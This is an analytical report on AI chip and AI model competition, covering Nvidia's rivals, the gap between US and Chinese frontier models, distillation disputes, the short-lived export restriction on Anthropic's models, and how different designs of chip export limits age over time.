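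Price gives Google a strong motive to use its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, while Nvidia's customers pay roughly $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300 as part of a larger system. The two chips do about the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic per second at peak, so Google pays between a quarter and a third as much for similar performance, although it also has to pay for its own designers and software. The saving on a whole system is smaller, because the chip is only part of the cost. Google, which wants to sell TPUs, estimates that saving at about 44% compared with a server using the original Blackwell chips.

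CUDA gave Nvidia little protection against Google's TPU, because Google writes its own software, can spread the cost over millions of chips, and did not need to win over outside customers to make the TPU worthwhile. Google, itself an Nvidia customer, later began competing with Nvidia for other customers, first by renting out TPUs through its cloud service. In October 2025 Anthropic committed to using up to a million of them. By early 2026 Google was supplying chips for data centres that Anthropic was building for itself, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy*.

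Few companies can design their own AI chips as Google does, but those few buy most of the chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon had installed about 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, at an estimated cost of $4,000 each. About a quarter of its capital spending still goes to Nvidia, and in August it agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs.

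Other attempts have gone badly even with a large budget and a guaranteed customer, which help but do not ensure a good chip. Microsoft's first AI chip, the Maia 100, never ran AI services on a large scale, and its successor arrived about six months late. Tesla spent years on a training chip called Dojo, then disbanded the team in 2025.

### Established rivals and start-ups

AMD has competitive chips but still sells far less than Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion in the spring quarter of 2026, when Nvidia's was $89 billion. At the end of 2025 it was shipping about 5% of the world's new AI compute. Its best prospect is OpenAI's commitment to 6 gigawatts of its MI450 chips. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD was already winning over customers before Huang resigned. However, some of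 AMD's growth may come from customers who couldn't get enough Nvidia chips, in which case they could return to Nvidia once supply improves.

Start-ups are less likely to succeed. Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Advisor Perspectives. A design can take years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it seldom works on the first try. The best-known start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, both tried to answer users' requests faster than a GPU can, but the two companies had very different outcomes.

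Cerebras builds chips the size of a dinner plate and markets them on speed. It signed deals with OpenAI and Amazon, won a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, and in May 2026 held the chip industry's largest initial public offering. It is an independent supplier, though still small compared with Nvidia.

Groq stopped being a rival in December 2025, when Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for its technology and staff. The purchase fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a monopolist will outspend a challenger, but Nvidia may simply have wanted Groq's engineers for a type of work in which Nvidia's chips face more competition. Either way, a start-up with a good idea does not always threaten a leader with this much cash.

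Google, Amazon, Cerebras and AMD are all American, so the United States would keep its lead if any of them overtook Nvidia. It would lose the lead only if a foreign firm such as Huawei overtook Nvidia.

### What changes when most compute runs models

Tom's Hardware reports that Deloitte projected running models would take two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Many of Nvidia's challengers are counting on the shift toward running models, which seems to weaken the hold of CUDA, Nvidia's software toolkit. Researchers who train models keep changing their code, so they need a toolkit that covers almost anything they might try. A company that runs a finished model does the same calculations millions of times, so it can pay once to adapt them to another chip and recover the cost over many requests.

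Buyers already divide their work this way. Meta runs models for Facebook and Instagram on its own chips and trains its most advanced models on Nvidia's. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, will only run models, at least initially.

Adapting the code has also become faster. The developer who used to need six to twelve months to move models to AMD's chips told JPMorgan that it now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. That is one developer's experience and probably close to a best case, but if it becomes typical, even a 12% advantage could justify switching. AI that can rewrite code this quickly should eventually make it easier to move training as well.

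The shift does much less to loosen Nvidia's hold on supply. Running a model takes a lot of memory, especially for AI agents, which have to keep track of earlier steps in long tasks. Every company that designs its own chips with HBM has to compete for the same packaging capacity at TSMC. Even Anthropic, which has said little about its plans for a chip, has asked SK hynix about memory for one.

Nvidia's hardware may be stronger at running models than at plain arithmetic. An Epoch AI index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, assuming that each request has about 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of earlier text in memory. According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips had about 73% of the world's capacity on this index in mid-2026, but 50% of the world's total peak 8-bit performance.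 Google's TPU v7 had about 14% of the capacity on the index.

These calculations are based on specifications and leave out software quality. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a system with Nvidia's B300 chips reached only about half of the calculated speed. AMD came out ahead of Nvidia in a different comparison, cited by JPMorgan, that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. So it is not clear who has the best chip for running models, and Nvidia's position there is already weaker than in training.

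Yearly releases have improved chips' capacity to run models more than their raw arithmetic speed. On the same index, the B300 in its usual system has eight times the capacity of an H200, though it is only a little over twice as fast at peak 8-bit arithmetic. A rival chip designed to beat the H200 would have been far behind the B300. The step to Vera Rubin should be smaller, at about 2.2 times, so rivals will have less catching up to do than after Blackwell.

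## How fast leadership in AI models changes

The best AI model changes far more often than the best AI chip. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on more than 50 standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single number. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. The 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks.

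The index uses a method from exam design called item response theory. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes how it works. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

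If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 12% on it, and a model at 160 about 88%. Epoch finds the capability number that best fits all of a model's known scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the scale for the other models.

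### Products, firms and countries

Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when a company overtakes its own model. Its September 2026 update lists 18 leading models from GPT-4 onwards, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model, as when o1 took over from the smaller o1-mini. The other nine moved the lead to a different company.

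| Level | Leaders, March 2023 to September 2026 | Changes | Median lead after GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 | 17 | about 7 weeks |
| Firm | 3 | 9 | about 11 weeks |
| Country | 1 | 0 | no change yet |

The median for firms doesn't show how much they differ. OpenAI led for about 80% of the period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Anthropic first took the lead in February 2024 and Google in March 2025, and no new firm has led since. Elon Musk's company xAI came within 0.6 points of the lead with Grok 4 in July 2025.

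Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, although GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. An earlier version of its data put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the September update reversed the order. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

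The leading country has not changed. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and the September data show the same. Epoch's table lists some of Google's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but no Chinese model has ever led.

Customers can also change models more easily than chips. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese models' share of business use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Developers who use such a marketplace probably switch more readily than most. Even so, nothing like CUDA seems to tie them to one supplier.

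### How far behind the followers are

Epoch measures how far China trails the United States by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

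The gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the day it is measured. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model scored 157.3 in Epoch's September data. The last American leader at that level was GPT-5.3 Codex, which lost the lead on 5 March, so the gap on announcement day was 4.4 months. The day before, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model, the gap was 7.1 months. By 1 September it had grown back to 5.9 months because no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3. The gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so the estimates journalists quote on release day tend to be the lowest.

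Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates of the gap in general capability and hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete, as Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models from May 2024 to December 2026 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and HeadTopics summarises his results in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

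| Comparison | Measure | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | Epoch's index, average | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| US and Kimi K3 | Epoch's index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| US and Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Closed and open | Epoch's index, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Closed and open | Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
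| Closed and open | Hacking tests (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Closed and open | Hacking index (Epoch) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months |

The measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmark. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's. According to scaling01, the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, Epoch's difficult mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests in Moonshot's own announcement, but those tests included no long documents, no hacking and little mathematics.

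Developers can also train models for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions. The gap on private benchmarks is probably closer to what a user with an unusual task would notice.

Hacking tests show a similar spread within a single study. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

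The measured lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Raschka counts from the day a model's weights become public, which can be weeks after the announcement. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the older closed model that it matched. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

Some analysts avoid this sawtooth pattern by drawing a smooth line through each side's releases, but this also changes the result. On Epoch's index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when comparing it with individual models, but 6.1 months behind when comparing trend lines. Epoch's estimate for open models also depends on the method. Epoch found a lag of four months, or eight points on the index. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, when the first reasoning models,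 which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, eight points would take nearly seven months. The two figures differ partly because the frontier moved faster than usual in the winter of 2026, so the leader had reached the follower's level more recently than the long-run trend would suggest.

Public release dates also don't show what companies have in their laboratories. Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American firms hold models back for longer than Chinese firms do, the true gap is larger than the published one. scaling01 thinks they do, and adds that American safety testing may account for another month, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

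A lead given as a percentage is harder to interpret than one given in months. Stanford's AI Index 2026 puts the American lead at 2.7% on one leaderboard. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K3 scored about 3% below Claude Fable 5. GPT-4, which is more than three years older than Claude Fable 5, scored only 22% below it, so a gap of a few per cent can amount to several months.

It is not clear whether the gap is closing. On AISI's tests, open models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by July 2026. Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates the gap would disappear within a year. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American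 ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. These forecasts extend short trends and deserve little weight. The most defensible estimate for 2026 is that the best Chinese models were usually four to seven months behind on broad tests and further behind on hard or unfamiliar ones.

### How capability spreads

A rival can learn a lot just from knowing that a method works, so new methods can spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored between o1-mini and o1 on Epoch's index, and published its weights and its method. Only weeks earlier, DeepSeek's V3 had been 9.8 months behind the closed models, the widest gap recorded in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* Reasoning gave followers a cheaper way to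 improve than building a much larger model. Because followers know what works, they can also spend less on experiments than the leader did, which is one reason why a large gap in compute produces a smaller one in models.

People who change jobs also take knowledge with them, in AI as in the industries that Lieberman and Montgomery studied. Firms rarely disclose what they learn from new employees, so it is hard to measure how much of the gap these hires close.

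Open weights spread capability most directly, since a developer can start from a finished model and train it further. But they explain little of how close Chinese models are to the best American ones, which are closed. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so their weights mainly help other developers catch up with China. Access to new open models may also be getting slower and more restricted. @IT reports that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Moonshot tightened its licence terms for Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model.

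Distillation is the most disputed way to catch up with a stronger model. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Both methods work through ordinary paid access, without the stronger model's weights. The technique is common, and DeepSeek used it openly when it released a version of one of Alibaba's open Qwen models trained on R1's answers alongside R1 itself. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of use forbid it.

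Anthropic has said several times that it traced distillation of its models to Chinese laboratories. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese firms of improper distillation and suggested it might impose sanctions or stop American companies from using Chinese models. Business groups objected, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter against restricting open models. By that weekend, 235 companies had signed it. Google and OpenAI joined a day late. Nvidia benefits when more companies run their own models, since they need chips to do it.

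On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

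Public evidence is not enough to determine how much distillation matters. scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation began. But the same pattern could also appear because followers know which direction to take, because developers train for well-known tests, or because the comparison picked the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. A larger gap on private benchmarks is consistent with both distillation and training for the test. Distillation is also a better explanation for a follower staying close than for a follower taking the lead, since a model trained on another model's answers mostly learns what that model can already do.

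### Restrictions on the models themselves

The United States has twice applied export controls to AI models as well as chips. The worldwide rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The second exemption reflected the view that controlling a model is pointless once anyone can download a better one.

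The limit of 10^26 operations was a poor guide to which models mattered. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 used about 3.5 times the limit but never led the index. GPT-5, which led for two months in 2025, used about two-thirds of the limit, although Epoch calls that estimate speculative. The rule was barely tested, because the Trump administration did not enforce the rule's controls on models, as Chris McGuire noted on ChinaTalk.

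The second attempt was much more abrupt. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter saying it needed a licence before any foreigner could use that model or Mythos 5. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a public rule, as Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

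Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said this was the only way to comply and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful that any export had occurred. Users receive a model's answers, never the model, and BIS had previously said that potential access alone to controlled technology does not count as releasing it. The department might have had a stronger legal case if it had put the models on its list of controlled products.

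The Commerce Department first eased the restriction by letting approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the rest on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then, which suggests that officials were mainly worried about misuse and were not trying to preserve a national lead.

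The government withdrew the restriction, so nobody knows how well it would have worked over a longer period. On Epoch's September scores, Fable 5 was only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, which the letter did not mention. For general use, then, foreigners could still buy a nearly equal model from another American company. Restricting one firm's model protects only that firm's lead over the next firm, which typically lasts weeks.

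If the government had restricted all American models at Fable 5's level, foreigners would have had to wait for an open or Chinese model at that level. Raschka's method matches each open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have scored higher than Fable 5. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in early November, so on that index the restriction on Fable 5 would have lost most of its effect in about five months.

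Hacking would have taken longer. By Epoch's measure, the best open model in October matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Fable 5 came out. Even then, few people could run such a model themselves, since Mozilla recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

These dates suggest that the argument is broadly right, and that a restriction on a model lasts about as long as the gap it protects. The relevant gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. This can be longer than the time since the leader was at the follower's level, and the two are equal only if leader and follower improve at the same pace. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was at a level the leader had reached about five months earlier. But extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, gave nearly nine months before either would match Mythos Preview,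 and extending the trend for Chinese models as a whole gave eleven.

A restriction could also lengthen the lead if followers depend on distillation, which means training on the leader's answers. If a follower would be six months behind with those answers and nine months behind without them, withholding the model would extend the lead from six months to nine. This is the strongest argument for restricting access, but it depends on how much distillation helps followers, and the two governments disagree about that. A company can also block the accounts it suspects of copying without cutting off every foreigner.

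The government could instead restrict whichever model is newest, and release each one when rivals catch up. This policy would last as long as American firms kept improving their models, but it would leave foreign customers permanently some months behind. A customer who gets an American model five months late has a good reason to choose a Chinese one available now. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open models in "perpetual catch-up". With a long delay, American firms would lose much of that advantage abroad.

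A lead of a few months can still be useful for preparing for a danger. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards, so that period ends for good when an equally capable open model appears. Anthropic had already used this approach without an export control. In April 2026 it launched Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a limited release to organisations that protect important software.

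## How a fixed performance limit ages

American chip rules set a performance limit, and any chip above it needs an export licence, whereas the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic applied to two named models. The limit stays the same until officials change it, while Nvidia's chips keep getting faster. A limit that keeps a buyer from only the newest chips in its first year will therefore keep them from ordinary ones too a few years later.

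### How the rules measure a chip

BIS bases its TPP measure on multiply-accumulate operations. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, a step that makes up most of an AI model's work. That counts as two operations, so:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

An H100 performs about 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16, or nearly 16,000. BIS does not count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

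Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-transfer criterion made some sense, because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. But Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering either number below its threshold. It cut the A100's transfer speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with the same kind of cut. Both matched the original chips' speed at the arithmetic that AI developers use.

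Slowing the links between chips slows training by a smaller proportion. If a group of A100s takes one second to compute a training step and 0.2 seconds to exchange the results, cutting the transfer speed by a third lengthens the exchange to 0.3 seconds, which makes the whole step only about 8% longer. Developers can also rewrite their software to exchange less data, as DeepSeek reportedly did with a few thousand H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes such gaps in the controls to an overreliance on static criteria, which let companies keep their chips just under the limits.

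In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-transfer criterion and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have replaced one fast chip with several small ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only about 4,000, but its density would be about 19, the same as that of the whole chip. The combined limits for data-centre chips are:

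| TPP | Controlled if performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any value |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit into the remaining space. Its TPP is just under 2,400, spread over about 814 square millimetres of silicon, the same area as the H100, so its density is only 2.9. The same TPP on less than about 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit. The H20 therefore uses as much silicon as an H100 to deliver about 15% of the arithmetic.

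The H20 had one big advantage over the H100, because neither TPP nor performance density takes memory into account. Its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. Bandwidth matters most when a chip runs a model, because the chip has to read the parameters it is using again for every token it writes. If those parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and the H100 at most 48 times, so the H20 can be faster for a single user. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it then does more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters, and it is far better for training.

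In December 2024, BIS set a bandwidth limit on HBM exports of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack. The limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company that could not buy the stacks separately could still buy an H20 with them attached. Washington closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or data-transfer speeds.

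### How the gap grows

A restricted buyer uses whichever is better, the best chip it may import or the best one its own industry makes. Its gap with the frontier, the fastest chip on sale anywhere, after *t* years is:

gap(*t*) = frontier(*t*) / max(limit, best domestic chip(*t*))

Suppose the limit equals the frontier on the day the rule takes effect, and the frontier then doubles every 1.43 years, as Nvidia's chips have done. Suppose also that the best domestic chip starts at a quarter of the limit and doubles every two years.

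| Years after the rule | Frontier | Limit | Best domestic chip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0× |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.6× |
| 4 | 7.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 7.0× |
| 6 | 18.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 9.2× |
| 8 | 48.3 | 1 | 4.0 | 12.1× |

The rule has no effect at first, but the gap with the frontier chip then widens quickly without further action by officials. After four years, the domestic chip reaches the limit and the gap is about sevenfold. From then on, officials could lower the limit to zero and the buyer would lose nothing, because the chips it allows in are no better than local ones. The ban on faster chips still matters, since without it the buyer could import the frontier chip.

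After the fourth year, the gap depends on how fast the domestic industry improves. In the example it keeps growing, but takes about five years to double. If the domestic chip's performance instead doubled every year, it would reach the limit after two years, when the gap was 2.6×, and the frontier after about 6.7 years, when the control would stop mattering. Recent evidence suggests that the domestic industry is improving more slowly than this. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

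Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's fastest chip with the fastest one it could export. Under the rules in force for most of 2025, the gap between the B300 and the H20 was 23.6×. It fell to 3.54× once President Trump agreed to sales of the H200. The October 2022 rule would have produced the same 3.54× gap if it had still been in force, because the H800, which that rule allowed, has the same TPP as the H200. The 2022 rule therefore put no effective ceiling on TPP.

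The 23.6× figure overstates how far behind Chinese buyers were because it leaves out Huawei's 910C. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the H200's processing power about 32% above the 910C's. The B300 therefore had about 4.7 times the processing power of the 910C, and the H200 narrowed that gap to 3.5×. Huawei had already overtaken the H20 on TPP, but the H20 still had more memory bandwidth, so a single figure cannot describe the gap both for work limited by processing power and for work limited by memory bandwidth.

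The formula is also based only on the best chip, not on how many chips the buyer can get. If the domestic industry makes too few, importing a slower chip can still be worthwhile. Whether it is also depends on price. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300 delivered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 but 2.57 times as much as the H200.

A fixed limit also covers more products as it ages. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the American rules applied to none of Nvidia's data-centre chips from before 2019 but to most of those released since 2020. If the limit stays where it is, it will eventually cover every new data-centre chip worth buying. People who want to protect only the most advanced chips will see this as a fault, while those who want the largest possible lead will see it as the control working as intended.

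### Letting the limit follow the frontier

American policy used to aim for a roughly constant lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that aim three weeks before BIS issued its first AI chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

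For the same example, the table compares the fixed limit with a limit that stays 18 months behind the frontier, a limit set at 110% of the best domestic chip, and a complete ban on sales.

| Years after the rule | Fixed limit | 18 months behind the frontier | 110% of best domestic chip | No sales at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 2.1× | 3.6× | 4.0× |
| 2 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 4.8× | 5.3× |
| 4 | 7.0× | 2.1× | 6.3× | 7.0× |
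| 8 | 12.1× | 2.1× | 11.0× | 12.1× |

A limit that trails the frontier is stricter only than a new fixed limit, and only for the first 18 months. After that it is the loosest of these designs by a growing margin, because the chips the buyer can import improve as fast as Nvidia's do. By the eighth year, the buyer could import chips that are almost six times as fast as those its own industry makes.

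Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that fixed limits soon fall out of step with the market, and that a sliding scale with safeguards would keep American companies in China while protecting the most advanced technology. Supporters also argue that Chinese chipmakers would have to compete with much better foreign products. When Washington let Nvidia's H20 back into China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stressed that Beijing was getting only the company's "fourth best" chip, as The Hill reported. But the fourth-best American chip may still be better than anything China can make, in which case selling it raises China's capability even though the American lead looks safe.

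### The H200 rule

The January 2026 rule is officially a higher fixed limit. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both numbers are a little above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200. To qualify, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit just under the limit.
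- Sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and several other countries.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

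The testing requirement also has a financial purpose. Because most of these chips come from Taiwan, routing them through an American laboratory lets Washington collect a 25% tariff, as Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. They doubt that officials can check what happens to the chips once they are in China, where buyers can pass them on through shell companies. They also think the rule leaves it unclear whether Washington wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or just influence how it develops.

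The 50% condition will become stricter over time. American customers are moving to newer chips, and once they stop buying the H200, the number Nvidia may send to China will stop growing.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in its announcement of the rule that export controls should evolve with technology, but the rule contains no schedule for updating them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned in *New AI Chip Export Policy* that the rule's reasoning still amounts to a sliding scale. If the H200 is safe to sell because Nvidia has something better, the same argument will apply to Blackwell chips once Nvidia has something better than those. So far Trump has opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. The rule also now has little practical effect. Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according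 to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

### Letting the limit follow the rival

Some members of Congress want to tie the limit to China's best chips instead of America's. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could not sell chips to China that are more than slightly better than the best it makes in commercially relevant numbers. BIS would set the level using TPP, performance density, data-transfer speed and memory bandwidth, based on a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies. Moolenaar introduced a bill to do this, the SCALE Act, in April 2026. It would set the limit at 110% of the performance of China's best chip, according to the committee's *Moolenaar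 Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*.

Such a limit is attractive because it never falls below what the buyer can get at home, so it doesn't lose its effect as a fixed one does. Chinese companies could always buy an American chip slightly better than their domestic ones, but would gain little capability from it. Moolenaar hopes this would keep them dependent on American hardware. He also argues that a clear formula would make future sales more predictable for American companies.

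However, a 10% advantage changes little, as the last two columns of the table comparing the designs show. For most purposes, a limit that allows only this advantage is close to a ban, and a Chinese buyer has little reason to accept a supplier that Washington could cut off just to get a chip 10% faster. Nvidia would also need a suitable product every year. It could disable parts of an existing chip, as it did for the H20, but that uses scarce silicon to make a deliberately slow product. The limit also depends on an estimate of what China can produce at scale, which is hard to make and easy to dispute.

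### Limiting the total

None of these designs limits how many permitted chips a buyer can have. A B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, so about 350,000 H200s have the same total TPP as 100,000 B300s, though they use more power and are harder to link together. In his letter, Moolenaar called this "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He proposed capping China's total compute, from both its own factories and American sales, at 10% of the American total, but his later bill left the cap out.

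Nvidia cannot design around a cap, but the United States can restrict only the compute that China imports. If China's own production reached 10% of American compute, the cap would leave no room for American sales and would not limit further growth in China's compute. BIS would also need good estimates of Chinese production and smuggled chips to know how much of the cap remained.

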